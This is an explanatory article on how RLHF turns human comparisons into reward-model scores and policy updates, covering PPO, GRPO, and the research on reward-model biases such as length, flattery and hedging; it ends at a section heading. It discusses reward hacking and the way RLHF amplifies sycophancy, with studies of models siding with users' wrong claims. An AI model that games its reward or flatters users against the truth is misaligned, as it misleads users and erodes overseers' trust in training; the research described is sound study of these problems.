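# Reward-model bias, score-maximising policy gradients and ranking-based alternatives in RLHF

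## How RLHF turns comparisons into scores and scores into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. It is mainly used to train language models, the systems behind chat assistants. People read several answers to the same request and mark which they prefer. A second neural network learns to predict these preferences by assigning a numerical score to any answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Converting people's rankings into scores requires an assumption about how people choose.

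*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gave the method its modern form, using Atari games and simulated robots. The goal was to train behaviours that are hard to write a scoring rule for, such as a backflip. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, which took them three to five seconds. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent to maximise it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for many of the tasks, and the backflip took about an hour of human time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the approach to summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended it to general requests and produced InstructGPT,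 the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

### The pipeline

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The model, viewed as a probability distribution over answers, is called a *policy*.

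Pretraining on web text produces a policy that continues documents rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that, given a question about the capital of France, may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by raising the probability of good answers that contractors have written to a set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. Later training starts from the resulting model, called the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and should not stray too far from it.

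Written answers are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title) that people often find it much easier to compare two candidates than to write an ideal one. The second stage therefore collects comparisons. For InstructGPT, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Raters agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons.

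In the third stage, engineers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In the fourth, they train the policy to produce answers that score highly. This stage needs prompts but no human labels, because the reward model scores the answers; Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

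### From comparisons to scores

A reward model usually starts life as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Engineers remove the final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, and attach one that outputs a single score $r(x, y)$. They then need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the gap between two answers' scores, $z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$, and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

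$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the user preferred this second answer. Suppose a reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that raters will choose the Ramaphosa answer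 about 82% of the time.

Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices. With $y_w$ for the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.20. It would have been 1.70 if the user had picked the Zuma answer. The size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Comparisons that the reward model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore contribute little, and training concentrates on the ones it gets wrong.

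Only the difference between two scores appears in this loss. Take any quantity $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer, and add it to every score for that prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change the predicted probabilities, so comparison data cannot determine that constant. Liu and colleagues express this in statistical terms by saying that only reward differences are identifiable. Scores on different prompts therefore share no common zero. A score of 2.0 on a question about South Africa and a score of 2.0 on a request for a poem need not mean equal quality. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, but a single overall shift does not remove the differences between the prompts'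 constants.

Multiplying the scores, however, changes the predictions. If both scores in the example double, the gap grows to 3.0 and the predicted probability rises from 82% to 95%. The data can contradict that prediction, so the loss determines the size of the gaps, provided that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The gap measures how reliably raters pick one answer over the other, which need not match how much better the answer is. A trivial advantage that everyone notices produces a wider gap than a serious one that half the raters miss. The Bradley-Terry model also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their contractors, so they built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

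### The objective

With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim would be a policy whose answers score as high as possible on average. The trouble is that the score is only a *proxy reward*. It stands in for the *true reward*, the quality that the raters were trying to judge, and the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers. Practitioners therefore add a charge for departing from the reference policy:

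$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and the policy's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. In effect, the KL term subtracts this logarithm, multiplied by the weight $\beta$, from each answer's score. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference policy to give a certain answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1, that answer's score drops by $0.1 \times \log 10 \approx 0.23$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to raise its score.

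*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al.) gives two reasons for this KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

The per-prompt constant doesn't change the best policy here either, because it adds the same amount to every policy's value. Rescaling does change the best policy, since doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the objective's exact solution, an answer's probability relative to the reference policy grows exponentially with its score, so the size of the gaps between scores directly affects what the trained model writes.

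### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Nobody can enumerate all possible answers to a prompt, so in practice training proceeds by sampling. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm compares the score with a baseline, roughly the score one would expect on that prompt. The difference is the *advantage*, $A$. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by a small step

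$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of this answer. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, with a step proportional to the size of the advantage. Averaged over many samples, these steps follow the gradient of the expected score, which is why these methods are called policy gradients.

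The baseline reduces noise. Suppose every answer to an easy prompt scores between 9 and 10. Without a baseline, training would strongly raise the probability of each sampled answer, even the poor ones, and only a very large sample would reveal the differences between them. With a baseline of 9.5, training immediately lowers the probability of answers that score below 9.5. As Lambert shows, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average step unchanged. It also cancels the arbitrary constant $c(x)$, as long as the baseline contains the same constant.

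InstructGPT's training used Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They wanted to take several steps on each batch of samples, and found that doing so with the plain formula often led to destructively large changes in the policy. PPO keeps track of the ratio $\rho$ between an action's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated the batch. For a language model the action is a single token. PPO then maximises

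$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big),$$

where clipping means replacing any value outside the interval with its nearest end. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops receiving any push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with negative advantage once its probability has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the version without any limit averaged −0.39 and the clipped version 0.82. Clipping restrains what a single batch can do to the policy. Over thousands of batches the policy can still travel a long way, and in RLHF the job of limiting the total distance falls to the KL penalty.

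PPO also gets its baseline from a trained network, called the *value network* or critic, which predicts from a partly written answer how much reward is still to come. This lets PPO compute a separate advantage for each token, but the extra network takes up memory. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) lists four large models that an RLHF run with PPO has to hold in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value network.

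Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the value network. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used it for its V3 model, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and scores all of them. The advantage of answer $i$ is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

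The group mean replaces the learned baseline. An answer's advantage is its score minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Suppose four answers to the South Africa question score 2.0, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.94, which gives advantages of 1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, and the clipping works as in PPO.

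Adding a constant to all four scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves these advantages unchanged. But GRPO standardises the scores without reducing them to ranks, so the advantages keep the scores' relative spacing. In this example, the gap between first and second place is three times the gap between second and third, in both the scores and the advantages.

### Best-of-N

A reward model can also improve answers without further training the policy. In *best-of-N* sampling, the policy generates $N$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ means stronger selection. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N as a simple optimiser to compare how summary quality changed when they selected by a learned reward model and by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference text. Best-of-N depends only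 on which answer scores highest, so transforming the scores without changing their order does not affect its result, but can change the result of PPO or GRPO.

### Learned rewards in 2026

RLHF was the main part of training after pretraining when ChatGPT appeared. It now shares that role with reinforcement learning from checkable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a typical example from mathematical reasoning, uses GRPO with rewards from a rule-based verifier and no KL penalty. Lambert observes that many reasoning projects have dropped the penalty.

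Many tasks have no such checker. Whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is warranted is a matter of judgement, so developers still rely on preferences for these tasks. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, along with some 10,000 prompts for its stage with checkable rewards. The final round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with preference reward models on general requests. Developers also use language models as judges, giving them a prompt with criteria for comparing two answers or grading one. Judges now produce some of the preference data, although in Lambert's account they tend to trail dedicated reward models on tests built for reward models. When a policy-gradient algorithm uses a judge's grade as the reward, the grade enters the update exactly as a reward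 model's score would.

Critics of this arrangement argue that learned scores err systematically, for instance by rewarding length or confidence for their own sake, and that training to maximise a score enlarges those errors by moving the policy towards whatever the score overrates. They conclude that objectives that use only the order of answers, not the gaps between their scores, would do better. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the conclusion also depends on the kind of error involved. Using only the order avoids the error when a score misstates the gap between two correctly ordered answers, but not when it puts the worse answer first.

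## What counts as bias in a reward model

A reward model can be wrong about an answer in many ways. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, call any disagreement between the proxy reward and the true reward a reward error, whatever its cause. A *bias* is an error that leans the same way whenever some feature is present. Take answers to one prompt $x$ that have the same true reward $R$, and compare the average score $r$ of those with a feature $\phi$ and those without it:

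$$b_\phi = \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid x, R, \phi \text{ present}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r \mid x, R, \phi \text{ absent}\big].$$

The reward model overrates the feature if $b_\phi$ is positive and underrates it if $b_\phi$ is negative. The arbitrary constant $c(x)$ cancels because both averages are for the same prompt.

Random noise in the labels does not systematically favour any feature. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) deliberately added such noise by flipping a random share of the preference labels before training. Suppose raters prefer one answer 82% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.5 in a Bradley-Terry model. If a tenth of all labels flip, the data show a preference of about 75%, and the gap in an ideally fitted model shrinks to 1.12. A true gap of 3.0 shrinks to 1.83. The scores move closer together, but their order stays the same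 and no feature gains at another's expense. With limited data, random flips also put some pairs in the wrong order, but collecting more comparisons reduces these mistakes. If the raters all favour long answers, more comparisons only give the reward model stronger evidence that length is good.

Honest disagreement can look like noise in a dataset, because in both cases the labels conflict. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses using the same rubric. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect. Interviews showed that the differences came from incompatible clinical frameworks, not carelessness. A single score cannot represent both sides of such a disagreement. If 60% of raters want reassurance and 40% want bluntness, the Bradley-Terry model scores the reassuring answer 0.41 higher than the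 blunt one. This gap accurately reflects the 60/40 split but does not describe any individual rater's preference.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy exploits an error in the reward model in a way that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The reward model's bias exists before any policy trains on its scores. A reward model that overrates rhyming answers is biased even if the policy never writes a rhyme, but in that case nobody will see any hacking.

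### Order errors and size errors

Suppose a reward model adds 2.5 points to any answer formatted as a bulleted list, and is otherwise perfect. Four answers to a prompt have true rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one of them is a list.

| Answer | True reward | Score if A is the list | Score if C is the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

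If the list is A, the reward model orders the answers correctly but gets the gaps between them wrong, which is a *size error*. If the list is C, it puts a worse answer ahead of a better one, which is an *order error*.

The size error doesn't affect best-of-N, which still correctly picks A, but it does affect policy training. With a KL weight $\beta$ of 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ under the true rewards and by $e^{3.5} \approx 33$ under the inflated ones. The error also changes GRPO's updates. Under the true rewards, B is above the group average and has an advantage of 0.45. The inflated score for A raises the average, so B's advantage falls to −0.06 and training pushes slightly against the second-best answer.

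Using ranks would correct the error when answer A is the list but not when answer C is, although the reward model has the same fault in both cases. The fault causes a size error or an order error depending on which answer has the favoured feature and how far apart the answers are in quality. If the true rewards were all within half a point of each other, a bonus of 2.5 would put any list first. A ranking method therefore protects less against a given bias when the competing answers are similar in quality.

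### Spurious features

A *spurious feature* is one that the score rewards although it does not itself make the answer better. Lamparth and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They list measurable features of an answer, $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big] \text{ does not depend on } \phi_i.$$

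In words, once the prompt and all the other features are known, learning the value of $\phi_i$ does not change the expected true reward. This expectation is over a stated collection of answers, so a feature may be spurious in one collection and informative in another.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives an artificial but clean example of bias. The researchers put a prefix that carried no information about quality in front of test answers, preferred and rejected alike, with probability 0.3. The accuracy of a standard reward model fell by 11.4 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and by 5.8 on unfamiliar ones.

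Length is harder to classify. Longer answers often cover more, so length predicts quality. If the list of features includes completeness, length may add no further information and count as spurious; otherwise it stands in for completeness and counts as relevant. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their definition will usually classify length as relevant, and so will miss some of the harm caused by a preference for length.

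A narrower test avoids the problem by holding correctness fixed while varying length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) produced three answers to each of a set of grade-school maths questions: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Their standard was that a reward model should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. This allows a mild preference for brevity, as long as it never outweighs correctness. All five reward models they tested failed. An older one favoured padding. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, favoured brevity instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The same test would be hard to run on requests for advice, where correctness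 is harder to hold fixed.

Reward models can be biased about features that matter to quality, as well as spurious ones. With expressions of doubt, they misjudge both how much the feature matters and in which direction. "I'm not entirely sure" improves a wrong answer but slightly weakens a right one. Fein and colleagues therefore wanted reward models to rank direct correct answers first, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. Every model they tested significantly preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, and hedging the correct answer cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

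### Biased relative to what

Flattery tests the definition in another way, because people sincerely like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a flattering model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-flattering model's, and trusted the flattering model more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective assistant lower for respect than an ordinary assistant or either of two sycophantic ones. Since these ratings were not mistakes or guesses, a reward model that scores flattery highly predicts these people's choices correctly.

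Such a reward model is unbiased if the target is what raters choose, but biased if the target is what is good for the user, because it has learned the raters' own bias. Someone has to decide what $R$ stands for before computing $b_\phi$, so the formula cannot determine which target is right.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used raters' choices as the standard for bias. They had a language model rewrite answers so that one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed roughly the same, then asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. Across all five features, the models they tested contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. By this standard, a model's preference for a feature counts as bias only to the extent that people don't share it. The models chose the list version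 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and reward models contradicted the majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as the human raters did, or slightly less often, but contradicted the majority of raters on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. Relative to these raters, the models therefore had little overall bias towards flattery but made many individual errors. After further training to penalise flattery, they contradicted the majority on 44.4% of the pairs. Someone who wants a reward model to discourage flattery would call this progress, even though the models agreed with the raters less often.

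Raters' choices also vary from one group to another. Lamparth and colleagues report an analysis of two preference datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, that tested the rule "prefer neutrality to information". Where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of human choices in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. A reward model that faithfully copied one group's choices would look biased when judged against the other's.

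A written standard makes the target more definite, but labels can depart from it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled preferences under a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to those labels gave sycophancy a positive weight.

On factual questions, a reward model's scores can be checked against an answer that does not depend on taste. For each of five reward models, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the model scored the correct option highest, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Because the questions were filtered this way, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the change.

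### Ranking accuracy and its blind spots

The usual measure of a reward model is its *ranking accuracy*, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. For a test set $\mathcal{S}$ in which each prompt has one preferred answer $y^+$ and $K$ rejected answers $y^-_k$,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[r(x, y^+) > \max_{k} r(x, y^-_k)\Big],$$

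where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With one rejected answer, guessing scores 50%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use three rejected answers for most of their 1,865 prompts, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 across six domains. That same model was among the five that Fein and colleagues tested, and it sided with the user's wrong suggestion on 31% of the questions it otherwise got right.

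One reason the two results are compatible is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Imagine 1,000 test pairs, in 50 of which the worse answer flatters the user. One reward model gets 50 pairs wrong, scattered at random. Another gets exactly the 50 flattery pairs wrong. Both score 95%, but the second has a fault that a policy can exploit on every prompt where flattery is possible. (Shang and colleagues have developed variants of the measure that weight mistakes by the harm they do in training.)

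A bias can raise a reward model's benchmark score. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that predict the labels in RewardBench 2. In the safety subset, an apologetic refusal predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared, so a reward model could gain accuracy there by detecting apologies rather than danger. By contrast, *SteerRM* (2026) cites results from another benchmark, RM-Bench, in which many reward models fell to nearly random accuracy on hard pairs built to separate style from substance.

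Accuracy doesn't measure errors in the size of the gaps between scores, because any change that preserves the scores' order leaves accuracy unchanged. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy can learn very slowly from even a perfectly accurate reward model if that model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. One subset of RewardBench 2 does test gaps, using questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It checks partly whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The overall leader scored 81.2 on this subset, while LMUnit-llama3.1-70b, which had a lower overall average, scored 90.6.

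The last difficulty is that a benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed collection of answers, usually from many different models. Razin and colleagues point out that during RLHF the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which change as training proceeds. A reward model might rank answers of 100 to 300 words very well but rank unreliably the 900-word answers that a policy has learned to produce. Lamparth and colleagues prove that test-set scores alone are not enough to certify that a fix for a bias has worked.

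Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score predicted results better for selection than for training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16, which chooses among answers from an unchanged policy. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models led to worse results because they had started from a different base model than the policy.

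Wen and colleagues measured the link between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement its policy achieved under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

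When Wen and colleagues drew the test answers from the model they were going to train, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose only to 0.65 for PPO, which seems to count against the worry about test answers. But those answers came from the model before training, not from the trained policy, and random label flips add noise without favouring any feature. Their comparison of answers of different quality is more relevant to the worry. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred test answers ranked near the top by the stand-in true reward. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy towards highly ranked answers, so the reward model's judgement of those answers matters most.

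## Where the biases come from

The label errors in Wen and colleagues' experiments were random, but real preference data also contain systematic errors with identifiable causes. Raters may share a preference, such as for answers that agree with them. Fitting a single score to raters who disagree can produce a preference that few of them hold. Length and formatting accompany good answers in the data, so the reward model learns to reward them too. The reward model is also built from a pretrained language model, which already has biases before it is trained on any comparisons.

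### Raters who favour agreement

The best-studied rater bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for it in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. They then used logistic regression to predict the rater's choice from these differences, so that each feature's weight reflected its effect with the others held equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

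Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer would win, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of winning. No single feature shifted the probability of a win by more than about 6 percentage points, equivalent to a Bradley-Terry score gap of roughly 0.24.

However, agreement is often the right response because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. They applied this method to three datasets: HH-RLHF;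 Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which samples raters in five countries to study differences in values.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
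| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

This preference is partly for correct answers. When the user made a valid factual claim, the difference was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. Invalid claims are more informative, and the datasets diverge on them. When such claims concerned moral or interpersonal matters, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' regression, these figures do not hold other features fixed, so a warmer tone or greater length may explain some of the differences. But they count against the idea that human raters in general reward flattery. How much raters reward it depends on who they are, which prompts they see and what instructions they receive.

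Language models that serve as judges can pick up the same preference from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then used GRPO to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the emphasising rubrics produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the suppressing ones. Rubrics for randomly chosen values moved agreement in both directions, so the effect depends on which values the rubric names.

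### The mixed-pair bias statistic

How often raters prefer agreement does not by itself settle what a reward model will learn from them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the quantity that does. Take a prompt $x$ in which the user states a false belief, and divide the reference policy's answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. A *mixed pair* consists of an endorsing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. For each mixed pair, convert the probability that raters prefer the endorsing answer into log-odds, then take the average:

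$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\left[\log \frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

This average is the *mixed-pair bias statistic*. It uses log-odds because they equal score gaps in the Bradley-Terry model. If raters follow that model and the data are unlimited, the fitted scores reproduce every preference probability exactly, so the gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$ equals the log-odds for each mixed pair. $B(x)$ is therefore the average score of the endorsing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones, a difference known as the *mean reward gap* or reward tilt. If raters pick the endorsing answer 55% of the time in every mixed pair, the reward model scores endorsement 0.20 higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that mild optimisation increases sycophancy when the average covariance between endorsement and score is positive.

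A majority for agreement does not guarantee a positive tilt. Suppose that 80% of the endorsing answers are polite confirmations that beat any correction 70% of the time, and 20% are so fawning that they win only 2% of the time. Raters then prefer endorsement in 56% of mixed pairs, but the average log-odds are

$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times (-3.89) \approx -0.10,$$

so the reward model scores endorsement slightly lower on average. The raters' intense dislike of a few answers outweighs their mild liking for many. A method that kept only the order of the scores would discard that intensity. In 80% of mixed pairs the endorsing answer has the higher score, so average ranks would favour endorsement where average scores do not.

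Real choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. The model requires gaps to add up, so that the log-odds of $a$ against $d$ equal those of $a$ against $c$ plus those of $c$ against $d$. Shapira and colleagues constructed preferences over four answers that break this rule. In their example $B(x)$ is 0.32, and yet the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They also proved a limit on such discrepancies. Suppose that on mixed pairs all probabilities, actual and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and that the fitted model's predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average. Then

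$$\text{mean reward gap} \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$ and an average error of 3 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.33. Rater bias is then certain to produce a positive tilt only if $B(x)$ exceeds 0.33. Raters would produce a $B(x)$ of 0.33 if they chose endorsement about 58% of the time in every pair.

To see how common tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer ("Are you sure?"). In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128. On roughly 30% to 40%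 of prompts, the answers written to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for challenges than for wrong guesses.

Because the user is wrong in these prompts, a positive tilt means that the worse group of answers scores higher on average. However, the two instructions may also have produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so an encouraging tone could account for part of the gap. Raters were not asked to compare the same answers, so only the theorem links rater bias to these particular tilts, and other causes could have contributed.

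Raters may favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief, or because they do share it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared belief makes the bias strongest when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, because a user with a misconception will then reward answers that repeat it. The large preference for agreement with invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but it is weak evidence because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

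### Raters under strain

A rater's judgement may also change with the conditions of the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if sustained stress shifts what people prefer. They let the preference score depend on the rater's state $s$, which includes mood, attention and self-control. The reward model never observes $s$, so it learns from the average over states:

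$$\bar{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sigma\big(r(x,y \mid s) - r(x,y' \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Independent variation in raters' states around a stable norm acts like random label noise, but a persistent shift in the mix of states does not average out. In a hypothetical dataset, 70% of labels come from rested raters, who prefer a blunt answer to a comforting one 60% of the time, and 30% come from exhausted raters, who prefer the comforting answer 80% of the time. The comforting answer wins 52% of the comparisons overall, so the reward model ranks it first.

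Shared working conditions would also make raters' errors more alike. Quality checks that look for disagreement between raters would then miss these errors, and a thousand labels would carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but have not measured the effect. Most public evidence of psychological strain concerns workers who label harmful content. There is much less direct evidence about ranking answers, though the two researchers note that the same contractors may rotate workers between the two tasks.

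### Pooling raters who disagree

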